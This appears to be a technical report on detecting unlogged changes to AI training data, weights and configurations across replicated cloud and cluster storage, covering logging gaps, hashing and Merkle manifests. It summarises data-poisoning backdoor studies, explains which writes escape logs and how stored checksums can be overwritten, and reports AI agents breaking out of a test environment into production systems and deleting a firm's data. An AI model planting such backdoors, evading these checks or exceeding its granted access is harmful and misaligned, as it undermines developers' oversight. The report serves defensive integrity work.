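# Detecting unlogged changes to AI training data, model weights and configurations across replicated storage

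## What an unlogged change is and what it takes to see one

Training a large AI model starts from stored files: a dataset, a configuration with the run's settings and, in many cases, the weights of an earlier model (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers keep copies of these files in several places because the training machines need them close by. They also change the files often, for example to filter out bad documents or correct a setting, and a careful developer logs each change. Detecting unlogged changes means finding where the stored files don't match that log.

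Security engineers treat unlogged changes as an integrity problem. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, adopts a definition of integrity for data in movement: the degree to which the data "has verifiably not been changed unexpectedly by a person or NPE" (a non-person entity, such as a program). Because the definition requires verification, a copy that nobody can check does not meet it, even if nobody has changed the copy.

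In this report, an artefact is a dataset, a set of model weights or a training configuration. The origin is the store that holds the approved version of an artefact, and a replica is any copy elsewhere, including caches and staging areas. A change record is a log entry of who changed which artefact, when and how. An unlogged change is a difference between an artefact's actual state and the state that its change records imply.

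A hypothetical developer has a 200 TB text corpus, split into 200,000 files, or shards, of 1 GB each. Its latest checkpoint (the saved state of a training run, here only the weights) holds 700 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 1.4 TB. One configuration file of a few kilobytes sets up the run. The developer copies all of this from the origin to three clusters, so it has 800,000 shard files to account for, not counting caches.

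### From the origin to a cluster's disks

A transfer job reads one of those shards, number 41,207, from the origin and writes it to a cluster's shared file system. Days or weeks later, a staging program copies it to the local disks of the machines that will train on it, because local disks deliver data faster than a file system shared by thousands of processors. The training program then reads the local copy into memory, so the model learns from the third copy of the shard and not from the first, which the developer approved.

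At every hop, a program can write to the data, an account has permission to run that program, and a log may or may not cover the write. Suppose the developer logs every write at the origin and none on the local disks. An engineer who logs in to one training machine can replace shard 41,207 there, and the origin's log will remain complete and accurate because it covers only the origin's copy. To detect the change, the developer needs either to log local writes or to check the local bytes before training uses them.

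### Comparing the record with the bytes

A detector finds unlogged changes by applying the logged changes, in order, to the last approved state and comparing the result with the bytes on disk.

Suppose the developer approves the corpus on Monday. On Wednesday an engineer runs a filter that strips email addresses from 312 shards, and the change record lists those shards with a fingerprint of each new version. The expected state is now 312 new shards and 199,688 old ones. If a cluster holds the 312 new shards, 199,687 old ones and one shard that matches neither version, that shard has undergone an unlogged change. If another cluster still holds the old versions of all 312, the filtered files never arrived there. This is a mismatch even though nobody tampered with anything, and a run on that cluster would train on email addresses that were logged as removed.

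Detecting an unlogged change requires a change record exact enough to compute the expected result from it. An entry such as "cleaned the data" is too vague for this. Detection also requires reading the files' bytes, since a program can replace a file's contents and leave its size and modification date as they were.

The log can fail in three ways, some easier to detect with the comparison than others. The easiest to detect is a change that nobody recorded, because the bytes differ from the expected state.

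Someone may instead delete a record. If an intruder alters a shard and erases the log entry for that change, the shard's bytes still disagree with the rest of the log, but an investigator cannot tell whether the entry was deleted or never existed. The intruder could also delete the record of Wednesday's filter and put the 312 unfiltered shards back. The log and disk would then agree, and the comparison would pass. Only a log designed to reveal deletions can catch this.

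The record can also be false. For example, an engineer might replace a shard and log the new fingerprint as the output of the email filter. The shard then matches the record, so the developer has to test the record itself by checking whether someone with the authority to approve the change signed it, and whether rerunning the filter on the old shard produces the logged fingerprint. False entries can concern results too. *The Missing Half* (2026), which classifies harmful acts by AI models during training, lists tampering with data, configurations and checkpoints alongside tampering with system logs and recorded metrics. Its example of tampering with metrics is an edit to a results file that changes the training accuracy from 75% to 99%.

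### Checksums, hashes, trees and signatures

Comparing 200 TB byte by byte across three clusters would mean moving the whole corpus again for every check. Fingerprints avoid that.

A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents. The common CRC-32 checksum is 32 bits long. After a transfer, the receiving side recomputes the checksum, and if the result differs, the copy is damaged. But engineers designed checksums to catch accidental damage, and anyone who deliberately alters a file can adjust a few other bytes so that the checksum stays the same.

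A cryptographic hash prevents that. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte value. Changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated value, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a different file with the same value. The hashes of all 200,000 shards take up 6.4 MB.

A Merkle tree condenses such a list into one hash. With four shards A, B, C and D, a hash function H, and ‖ for joining two values end to end, it looks like this:

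```
hA = H(A)   hB = H(B)   hC = H(C)   hD = H(D)
hAB = H(hA ‖ hB)        hCD = H(hC ‖ hD)
root = H(hAB ‖ hCD)
```

If one byte of C changes, then hC, hCD and the root all change, while hAB stays the same. Two clusters can therefore compare their 32-byte roots and stop if they match. If the roots differ, the clusters follow the branch whose hashes differ down to the altered shard. The tree also allows short proofs that a shard belongs to the set. Someone who knows only the root can check C if given C, hD and hAB. The checker hashes C, combines the result with hD, combines that with hAB, and compares the final hash with the root. For 200,000 shards, a proof needs at most 18 hashes, or 576 bytes.

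A digital signature establishes who computed a hash, which hashing alone does not. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Signing the Merkle root covers every shard beneath it. The NSA recommends that the developer sign the original dataset and that whoever revises it sign each revision.

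The signature matters because a stronger hash does not protect a stored checksum from being overwritten. If a cluster stores each shard's checksum in a file beside the shard, an account that can write to that directory can replace the shard, compute the replacement's checksum and overwrite the stored value. The next check will then find that the checksums match. This works with SHA-256 as well as CRC-32, because the person making the change stores the new file's correct hash and never has to forge a file that matches the old one. The reference value therefore has to be stored where that account cannot write, or be signed with a key that the account cannot use. An account with access to both the shard and the signing key can sign the replacement's checksum, and the check will still pass.

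Even a plain list of hashes is very useful if whoever changes the data can't also change the list. Some public image datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download. The NSA estimates that gaining enough control of a dataset to poison it can cost as little as $60. It recommends that curators attach a hash to every item and that downloaders discard any item that doesn't match its hash.

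### Who and what makes such changes

| Source of the change | Access | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty software or hardware | Whatever the service account can write | A copy job cuts a shard short and exits without an error |
| Careless engineer | Ordinary write permission on a cluster | An engineer fixes a setting by hand on one cluster and forgets the other two |
| Insider acting deliberately | The same permission, plus knowledge of which writes go unlogged; administrators may also be able to edit logs | An employee replaces a shard on local disks only |
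| Intruder | The permissions of a stolen account, and any the intruder can add | An attacker swaps the checkpoint for one trained elsewhere |
| AI agent with valid credentials | The permissions its operators gave it, sometimes wider than they realise | An agent edits a configuration to get a failing job to run |

A name in a log is not enough to determine which row applies. If an intruder uses an engineer's credentials, the log shows the engineer's name, and accidental corruption may not be recorded under any name.

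*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, ranks nation states as the most likely deliberate actors, with access through network intrusion, recruited employees or suppliers. It rates insiders as moderately likely and singles out executives, who often have the authority to override security controls. It also lists terrorist groups, but with access only to public datasets, which does not let them reach replicas. The report treats the swap in the table's fourth row as the most worrying direct attack on weights. Crude damage to weights sharply increases the model's error, but a competent replacement model may not show up in tests at all, so the report recommends checksums and signed checkpoints.

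Banerjee and Aarne also list misaligned AI agents with direct access to training infrastructure, though they judged that current models probably could not carry out such an attack. Agents have since obtained that kind of access. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, they gained administrator rights on several internal clusters. They were apparently looking for the test answers and not attempting sabotage, but administrator rights on a cluster are generally enough to rewrite the replicas stored there.

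An agent also does not need to break in to alter stored data. Blaze Media's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data* relays an account from the founder of PocketOS, a software firm, that it lost its production database and backups when a coding agent used an access token whose permissions the firm had not understood. An edit to one file with the same token would have been much easier to overlook than that deletion.

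### How small a change can matter

Even one altered shard in 200,000 may be more than a developer can tolerate. The best-known evidence comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they tested how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

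The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. They trained 72 models in total, including extra runs with larger and smaller amounts of clean data and three random seeds for each set-up. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a genuine text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as success.

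The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with rises above 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this didn't protect it. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 1.7 MB of text. In the invented corpus it would be one part in 120 million, and it would fit into a single shard with 99.8% of the space left over. A spot check of 2,000 randomly chosen shards would miss that shard 99 times out of 100. (Souly and colleagues scattered their documents through the training data, so a single poisoned shard matches their set-up only if the training program shuffles text across shards.)

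The figure of 250 may not hold for other backdoors or models. Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that corrupt code or bypass safety guardrails. The largest model tested was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

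Later studies used larger doses of poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script, then put models of up to 4 billion parameters through clean post-training. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned and the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. A rare string was a much less effective trigger, and cutting the poison to 2,500 documents lowered its rate from 20.0% to 1.4%, in a single run per setting. *SilentCall* (2026) found that a hidden tool-call backdoor planted during fine-tuning never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples but commonly did from about 1,000. Here too, the result depended on the number of poisoned examples rather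 than their share of the data.

The evidence is mixed on whether backdoors survive later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training (which teaches a model to favour better-rated answers) disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. But the same kind of training had almost no effect on the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining.

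Even so, the larger doses take up little storage. The 0.1% that Hu and colleagues used was 100 million tokens, perhaps 400 MB, which is less than half of one shard. A developer also can't count on noticing the effect in the finished model. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which studies a training pipeline for audio data, similarly concludes that routine accuracy monitoring catches neither flipped labels nor backdoors, while hashes on the processed data files catch both.

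Hashes reveal only changes made after someone computed them. Researchers who study poisoning mostly consider an outsider who plants documents on the public web. If a developer downloads those documents, approves the corpus and then hashes it, the hashes will match the poisoned dataset. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that trains models and issues a verifiable inventory of what went into them, and it acknowledges that malicious but valid datasets evade the platform's checks. Developers have to screen for such datasets before approval. Once the corpus is approved and hashed, the size of a change doesn't affect whether the hashes reveal it, since inserting 1.7 MB of text into a one-gigabyte shard alters its hash just as surely as replacing the whole shard would.

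## Mapping the copies and finding where changes leave no record

A hash reveals an inserted document only if the developer checks the copy that contains it, and a developer can check only the copies it knows about. The developer therefore needs an inventory that lists every place where an artefact is stored, who can write there and which log should record each write.

### Taking the inventory

In the running example, the origin is a bucket (a named container for files) in S3, the object store of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Clusters A and B keep their copies on Lustre, a parallel file system that spreads files over many servers so that thousands of machines can read at once. Cluster C is in another region and reads from a second S3 bucket, which S3 fills automatically from the first. All three clusters stage shards on local disks. Clusters A and B write new checkpoints to Lustre, and cluster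 C writes them to S3 Express One Zone, a faster type of S3 storage.

The developer can build the inventory in five steps:

1. Follow each artefact forward from the origin. List every job that copies it and every place where those jobs write, including backups and temporary directories.
2. Trace it backward from training. On one machine in each cluster, list the files that a run opens and find out which program put each one there.
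3. Compare both lists with the storage systems' capacity reports. A forgotten 200 TB copy will stand out there. A configuration of a few kilobytes won't, so search code repositories, container images and home directories for it.
4. For each place, list the accounts that can write to it, including administrators, service accounts and AI agents. Take the list from the permission system, because people forget what they have granted.
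5. Name the log that should record a write, and the people who can switch that log off or edit it.

The backward search in step 2 is easy to skip, but it finds copies that the forward search misses. For example, a data-loading library may keep its own cache that doesn't appear in any transfer job's settings.

Step 5 matters because an administrator who controls both a store and its log can change both together. Splitting that control helps even before the developer makes the log tamper-evident. If cluster C's bucket belongs to a separate AWS account and someone writes to it from the main account, CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, can deliver the record to both accounts. An administrator of only one account then cannot alter the other account's copy.

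### Which writes the storage logs miss

A developer that has never changed S3's logging settings has no record of who replaced a shard. CloudTrail separates management events, such as creating a bucket, from data events, such as reading or writing an object. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail does not log data events by default. S3 can also keep server access logs, which list the requests a bucket receives, but *A Guide to S3 Logging* points out that a default account has neither these logs nor records of data events.

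To close this gap, the developer needs a trail (a standing instruction to CloudTrail to save events) that includes data events. AWS's security guidance *WKLD.07* recommends this for every bucket with sensitive or business-critical data. The trail also has to select the right buckets. In an example in AWS's *Logging data events*, a trail for one bucket does not log an upload to another, so a trail that selects only the origin's bucket would miss every write to cluster C's replica.

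Cost is a weak reason to leave write logging off. AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2*. If an upload program sends each of the 200,000 shards in one request, logging the upload costs 20 cents. If it sends each shard in 125 parts of 8 MB, the upload takes about 25 million requests, and logging them costs about $25 plus storage. Logging reads can cost much more because each run repeats them, but a trail can log only writes.

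A CloudTrail data event identifies the user or role, the source address and the operation, and it usually arrives within five minutes. Data events don't cover the actions of lifecycle rules, which move objects to cheaper storage or delete them after a set time, so a forgotten rule could remove shards without leaving a CloudTrail entry. Server access logs record such deletions, according to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*, but can take a few hours to arrive.

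S3 also offers journal tables, an optional record of how each object changes. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 3* says they cover creation, deletion and moves between storage classes, typically within 15 minutes. They identify the requesting account or service but not the individual user or role. AWS also warns that fields can be blank if someone overwrites or deletes an object before S3 records its details. A developer that wants to record both who made each change and which deletions were automatic therefore needs CloudTrail plus one of the other two.

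Older AWS documentation could mislead a developer planning cluster C's checkpoint store. In September 2025, the China-region edition of *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* still listed object-level logging for S3 Express One Zone as unsupported. AWS had announced that logging in July 2024, in *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports logging of all events*, and had documented it for the China regions by June 2026. The July 2026 guide for AWS's European cloud lists both Express One Zone and Outposts (S3 storage on a customer's own premises) among the types that CloudTrail can log. Objects in archive classes such as Glacier are stored in ordinary buckets, so the ordinary logging setting covers requests for them.

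The remaining gap is that object-level logging for Express One Zone is off by default, and the administrator has to add it as a separate resource type. It also requires advanced event selectors, the more precise of CloudTrail's two ways to choose which events to log, according to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*. An older trail with basic selectors will miss cluster C's checkpoints even if it logs every write to the corpus.

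Google Cloud Storage has a similar default. Its Admin Activity logs, which customers cannot switch off, cover changes to buckets and permissions. Its Data Access logs cover creating, overwriting and deleting objects, but an administrator has to enable them and can exempt particular accounts. A developer using Google's store should enable the data-write category and make sure the transfer account isn't exempt.

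On clusters A and B, the equivalent record is the Lustre changelog. Lustre stores file names, owners and dates on metadata servers and file contents on other servers. The metadata servers can log an entry when a program creates, renames or deletes a file, or closes one after writing. But they log nothing until an administrator registers a consumer (a program that reads the entries), and they discard entries once every consumer has acknowledged them. The developer therefore needs a consumer that saves each entry outside the cluster before acknowledging it. An entry can identify the file, the user's numeric ID and the client machine, but not the new bytes or their hash, so the developer has to read the file separately to learn what changed.

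Local disks often have the weakest record of changes. Linux can log writes to a directory, but an administrator must add a rule for that directory, and anyone with root access can remove the rule. Sending log entries off the machine as they occur preserves those written before the rule was removed. Giving training accounts read-only access to the staged shards also reduces how many writes need logging.

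### What a copy loses

Suppose an engineer replaces shard 41,207 at the origin, and the origin's trail records her role. S3 then copies the new version to cluster C's bucket using a role that the developer specified in the replication settings, as AWS's *Setting up permissions for live replication* explains, so the second write doesn't use the engineer's identity.

A 2022 notification from a destination bucket, posted in answer to the forum question *Does S3 Object Replication trigger ObjectCreated event?*, looks like a record of an ordinary upload. It has one field for the identity that made the write and none for the original uploader. AWS documents another S3 event format in which the requester field holds only an account number or the name of an AWS service.

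CloudTrail also has an event for the start of a copy, InitiateReplication. AWS's guide describes only one field specifically for this event, a count of the annotations (extra information attached to an object) on the source object at that moment. The count doesn't show who wrote the shard or what is in it. S3 can also send replication notices, but AWS designed them to report failures and delays, so a prompt copy of the wrong data triggers no warning.

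An investigator can often find out who made a replicated change. According to AWS's *Replicating objects within and across Regions*, S3 replicas keep the original's creation time and version ID, which identifies a particular stored version of an object. The investigator can take the version ID from the copy in cluster C and look for the matching write in the origin's log. This works only if the origin was logging data events at the time and the developer kept the log.

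Clusters A and B have no such link. The transfer job writes every shard under its own service account, so Lustre records the same account whether the shard came from the approved corpus or from an engineer's test directory. The job should therefore keep its own record of the source's version ID, the shard's hash, the destination and the approval for the copy.

Copying tools can also leave a damaged file in place. By default, the widely used tool rsync skips any file whose size and modification date match the source. If a disk error alters shard 41,207 on cluster A, the shard's size and date usually stay the same, so the nightly rsync will skip it and finish without reporting an error. Rsync can compare checksums of the contents instead, but it then has to read all 200 TB at both ends.

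Replication copies bad changes at the origin as well as good ones. S3's live replication copies each new or updated object automatically, and with a timed option AWS aims to copy 99.99% of new objects within 15 minutes. If an engineer overwrites a shard by mistake, cluster C's copy will soon match the origin's and comparing the two won't reveal the mistake, so the developer has to compare both with the approved state. Two-way replication would also copy a mistaken write in cluster C's bucket back to the origin. Replicating in one direction and letting only the release process write to the origin avoids this.

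Deletions, however, often fail to spread. When someone deletes a specific version of an object, S3 doesn't delete it from the replica, according to AWS's *What does Amazon S3 replicate?*. Under the current settings format, S3 doesn't replicate ordinary deletions by default either. AWS presents the first rule as protection against malicious deletion, and it is useful for that. But if the developer removes a shard from the origin for legal reasons, cluster C may go on training on it. The change record for a removal should therefore list every replica and the time its copy was deleted.

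### Settings outside the configuration file

Configurations need separate treatment because the settings a run uses may not match any stored file. A training program typically starts with the defaults in its code, then applies the configuration file, environment variables (settings it inherits from the system that launches it) and command-line arguments. Later values usually replace earlier ones, though the order varies between programs.

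Suppose the approved file sets the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to 0.00015. An engineer on cluster B doubles the rate for a quick test by adding a command-line argument to the launch script, then forgets to remove it. Cluster B's configuration file still matches the origin's byte for byte, but every run there uses 0.0003.

An environment variable can have a larger effect. If the program uses one to locate its data, an outdated value could make a run use last month's corpus, which still contains the email addresses. That corpus may still match its own hashes.

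| Source of the setting | Missing record | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line override | The full command and who launched it | The job scheduler saves both for every run |
| Environment variable | The values when the program started | The launcher saves the variables that affect training, leaving out passwords and keys |
| Changed default in a container image (a packaged copy of the software) | The exact image and the defaults inside it | The launcher records the image's hash, and engineers build images only from reviewed code |
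| Movable version label, such as "latest" | The version behind the label when the run started | The launcher replaces the label with a hash before the run, and the registry logs every move of the label |

Movable labels are awkward because what a configuration refers to can change while its text stays the same. If the file specifies the "latest" image, two runs a day apart may use different software. Two clusters may also use different software on the same day if one has cached the older image.

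The most useful single record is the resolved configuration, which is the complete settings after the program has applied every default and override. The program should save it at the start of each run, in a form that the developer can hash and compare with the approved settings. It should also save the exact software version, because a code change can alter what a setting does without changing its value.

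### Changes at ByteDance and xAI

In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training in a research project and that it had dismissed him in August. It denied any effect on its commercial projects, online services or large models, and called rumours of 8,000 affected processors and tens of millions of dollars in losses seriously exaggerated. ByteDance later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

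ByteDance's public statement did not explain what he had altered or how the company found out. Anonymous posts described months of disrupted experiments, but ByteDance did not confirm those details. The case shows that someone with legitimate access can sabotage training, but it offers little guidance on which log or check would have revealed the changes.

More is public about two incidents at xAI in 2025. Both involved the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before a user's message, so they concerned deployment settings rather than training. In February, users found that the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, confirmed that an employee had made it without checking with anyone else at the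 company.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI confirmed that someone had modified Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and bypassed the company's code review, but did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

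In both incidents, outside users noticed the problem. xAI could give the time of the May change quite precisely, so it probably had some record of the change. An automatic comparison between the live prompt and the last reviewed version could have raised an alarm within minutes. Developers need such a comparison even more during training, because the public isn't watching the run and the effect of a changed setting may take weeks to appear.

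### Testing the coverage

An inventory lists the logs that should exist, but some of them may not. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes responding to incidents where staff had used unapproved AI tools. Some organisations took three days to discover that they couldn't find their logs or had never stored them. Others wrongly believed they were logging certain events. Wityak draws on casework and gives no rates, but a developer can check its own logs directly.

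To check every path in the inventory, an authorised tester creates a small file with a unique name on each one, overwrites it and then deletes it, noting the time and account for each operation. A second person, who doesn't administer the store, searches the log for the three operations. Each record should identify the account, the file, the time and the type of change.

The marked file has to be in the same directory as the real shards. Some logs can cover one directory and not another, so a test in a separate directory might pass while writes to the corpus go unrecorded. To keep training runs from reading the file, the tester excludes it from the training program's list before creating it.

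The tester should use each route by which data normally arrives. On cluster A, the tester writes once through the transfer job and once from an engineer's account, because the two may leave different records. For cluster C, the tester writes a file to the origin, waits for S3 to copy it and checks that both logs contain the same version ID. To test the configuration path, the tester launches a short run on each cluster with a harmless override, such as a new run name, and checks whether the override appears in the saved settings.

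A missing record counts as a failure only after the log's normal delay has passed. AWS delivers CloudTrail records on a best-effort basis, usually within about five minutes, while server access logs may take a few hours.

For the invented developer, the first test might turn out like this:

| Place | Who can write | Log and who controls it | Test result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin bucket | Release service, two storage administrators | CloudTrail, security team | Complete records | None needed |
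| Cluster C's replica bucket | Replication role, cluster C's administrators | CloudTrail, security team | No record, because the trail selects only the origin's bucket | Add the replica bucket to the trail and match version IDs with the origin's log |
| Corpus and checkpoints on cluster A's Lustre | Transfer job, training jobs, 40 engineers | Changelog, cluster A's administrators | Transfers appear only under a shared service account | Have the transfer job record the source version and the approval |
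| Corpus and checkpoints on cluster B's Lustre | Transfer job, training jobs, 25 engineers | Changelog, cluster B's administrators | No record, because the changelog has no consumer | Register a consumer that saves entries outside the cluster |
| Local disks on all clusters | Staging program, machine administrators | Linux audit log, machine administrators | No record, because no rule covers the staging directory | Add a rule and send entries off the machine |
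| Cluster C's checkpoint store | Training jobs, cluster C's administrators | CloudTrail, security team | No record, because the trail uses basic selectors | Switch to advanced selectors and add Express One Zone |
| Configuration and launch settings | Anyone who can start a run | Job scheduler's log, platform team | The override is missing on cluster B | Save the resolved configuration and full command at every launch |

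Only the origin passes this test. The developer would fix each gap and repeat the test on that path. It would also hash the existing copies and compare them with the approved state, because a new log won't show changes made before it was switched on.

A passed test covers only the settings in place that day. An administrator may later reduce what a trail records, or a new cluster may start copying the corpus before anyone adds the cluster to the inventory. The developer should rerun the test on a schedule and after every change to storage or logging. It should also set an alert for changes to the logging settings, which CloudTrail records as management events.

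## Hashing datasets, weights and configurations into a reference manifest

A reference manifest is the list of hashes that defines the approved state of an artefact. The developer needs one because an inventory shows where its copies are, but not what each one should contain. The developer builds the manifest once, at the origin, and later checks every replica against it.

### Building the manifest

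For the corpus in the running example, the developer takes five steps:

1. Freeze the artefact. Stop all writes to the corpus, or choose one stored version of each shard and hash exactly those versions. Hashing 200 TB can take hours, and if someone replaces a shard halfway through, the manifest will describe a mixture that nobody approved.
2. List the files in a fixed order. Sort them by the raw bytes of their full paths, because alphabetical sorting depends on a machine's language settings. Record each file's path and size.
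3. Hash the full contents of each file with SHA-256.
4. Build the Merkle root. Each leaf should cover the file's path and size as well as its hash, so that the root changes if two shards swap contents. Record the number of files too.
5. Store the manifest where no account that can write the data can write. A separate cloud account with its own administrators and a retention lock is suitable. The release service also signs the root.

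The start of the result might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
release:  corpus-14     previous: corpus-13, root 5be0...
files:    200000        hash: SHA-256, whole files
root:     c41d...

shards/shard-041206.jsonl   1000000000   7a90...
shards/shard-041207.jsonl   1000000000   e2f3...
```

Written as hexadecimal text, the 6.4 MB of hashes take up 12.8 MB, because each byte becomes two characters. A Merkle proof for one shard needs 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. Each level of the tree doubles the number of leaves it can hold, so 17 levels are enough for 131,072 shards and 18 for 262,144. The checker also needs the shard's own entry.

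The rules for building the tree have to be exact, or two programs hashing the same data can compute different roots. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, hashes each item together with its position in the list, which fixes the order. The rules must also cover levels with an odd number of hashes. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which presents a system that checks models and datasets as they load into a graphics processor (GPU), describes adding a padding node.

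### Which hash to use

Some of the checksums that storage systems already keep are unsuitable for the manifest because they protect only against accidental changes. S3 supports ten checksum algorithms, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports five additional checksum algorithms* (2026), and calculates a CRC64NVME checksum if the uploader doesn't supply one. CRC64NVME is a longer relative of CRC-32, and neither protects against deliberate changes.

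Even with a stronger algorithm, S3 would store a correct checksum for any replacement shard, so the manifest needs checksums saved at approval.

Researchers have produced collisions, which are pairs of different files with the same hash, for the older hash functions MD5 and SHA-1. Nobody has shown a practical way to create a file that matches the MD5 hash of one someone else wrote. But an insider who writes the original shard could prepare a harmless and a harmful version with the same hash, get the harmless one approved and replace it with the harmful one later. SHA-256 is the safer choice because it has no known collisions.

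Even a SHA-256 value from S3 may differ from the one a cluster computes for the same shard. Programs usually upload large files in parts, and AWS's *Checking object integrity for data uploads in Amazon S3* explains that S3 then hashes each part and hashes the joined results. It does the same with MD5 to make the ETag, the identifier that S3 attaches to an object's contents. If a program uploads the 1 GB shard in 125 parts of 8 MB, the ETag is:

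```
MD5( MD5(part 1) ‖ MD5(part 2) ‖ ... ‖ MD5(part 125) ) followed by "-125"
```

With parts of 16 MB, the same shard has 63 parts and a different ETag. *I checked the ETag and SHA-256 of a file uploaded to S3*, a post on the blog of the cloud consultancy Classmethod, reports a test in which neither the ETag nor the SHA-256 value of a file uploaded in three parts matched the hash of the whole file. Copying can also change the checksum. S3 copies a one-gigabyte object in a single operation and computes a checksum of the whole object. AWS warns that if the object was first uploaded in parts, its checksum will therefore change even though its data does not.

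A developer that compares ETags between buckets may therefore get false alarms for all 200,000 shards. It should compare SHA-256 hashes of whole files instead. S3 can't produce these during a multi-part upload, but it can calculate them afterwards for stored objects, according to AWS's *Checking object integrity for data at rest in Amazon S3*. The developer doesn't have to download the corpus. AWS's *Compute checksums* says one job can process billions of objects and the report can take a few hours, although a job on the slower archive classes can take up to a week. The developer should give the job a version ID for every shard, because the job otherwise hashes the latest version.

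### How finely to hash

A hash of a whole shard reveals that something in one gigabyte changed, but not what. Finer hashes narrow the search and take up more space. If the average document is 4 KB long, the options for the corpus are:

| Unit | Number of hashes | Size of the list | Length of one proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard of 1 GB | 200,000 | 6.4 MB | 576 bytes |
| Chunk of 8 MB | 25 million | 800 MB | 800 bytes |
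| Document of 4 KB | 50 billion | 1.6 TB | 1,152 bytes |

Shard hashes are enough for most checks. If a shard's hash doesn't match, a developer that has kept the approved version can fetch it from the origin and compare the two shards directly.

Storing a hash of each document is worth the space when files get repackaged. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls dependence on exactness a key drawback of cryptographic methods, because even a minor change in wording produces a different hash. Compressing files also changes their hashes. If cluster B compressed its shards to save space, every file hash would change, but hashes of the documents' text would still match.

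A document's hash can also cover the information attached to it. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each leaf of the Merkle tree covers a training example, its label, its source and licence, and a hash that identifies the preprocessing. *Poisoned Acoustics* illustrates why labels belong there. Changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car", in a set of about 9,600 sound recordings, made a classifier mistake 95.7% of test trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The recordings themselves were untouched, so hashes of the audio files alone would have matched. (The classifier was small and had only about 182 trucks to learn from, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.)

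### Hashing weights tensor by tensor

A checkpoint consists of tensors, which are named arrays of numbers. Different programs may split it into files of different sizes. Sample code in *BrainSurgery* (2026), which describes a tool for editing weights, fills each file with tensors up to a size limit and then writes an index of which tensor is in which file. If the origin stores the 1.4 TB checkpoint as 280 files of 5 GB and cluster B saves it again as 140 files of 10 GB, none of the file hashes will match, even though every weight is the same.

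The contents of each file also differ because of its header. In safetensors, a common format for weights, every file starts with a header that lists the names, number formats, shapes and positions of its tensors, as *modelDNA* (2026) describes. Moving a tensor from one file to another changes both headers.

The developer therefore needs a hash for each tensor as well as each file. To compute a tensor's hash, a program loads the complete tensor, joining any pieces stored in separate files, and writes out its numbers in a fixed order. It then hashes these bytes together with the tensor's name, number format and shape. The shape matters because the same twelve numbers mean different things as a 2 × 6 array and as a 3 × 4 array. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking the outputs of neural networks, also includes the stride, which describes how the numbers are spaced in memory. A program that always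 writes out the numbers in the same order can omit the stride. For a checkpoint with 1,000 tensors, the hashes take up 32 KB.

Hashing tensors separately also lets the developer spread the work across many processors. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At the same rate per parameter, the invented checkpoint would take about three hours. Gan and Ghodsi checked models up to 269 times faster than their baseline by hashing in parallel on a GPU. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes splitting very large tensors into fixed-size chunks, hashing the chunks of each tensor in parallel and hashing the joined results. The manifest then has to record the chunk size, for the same reason that the part size matters in S3.

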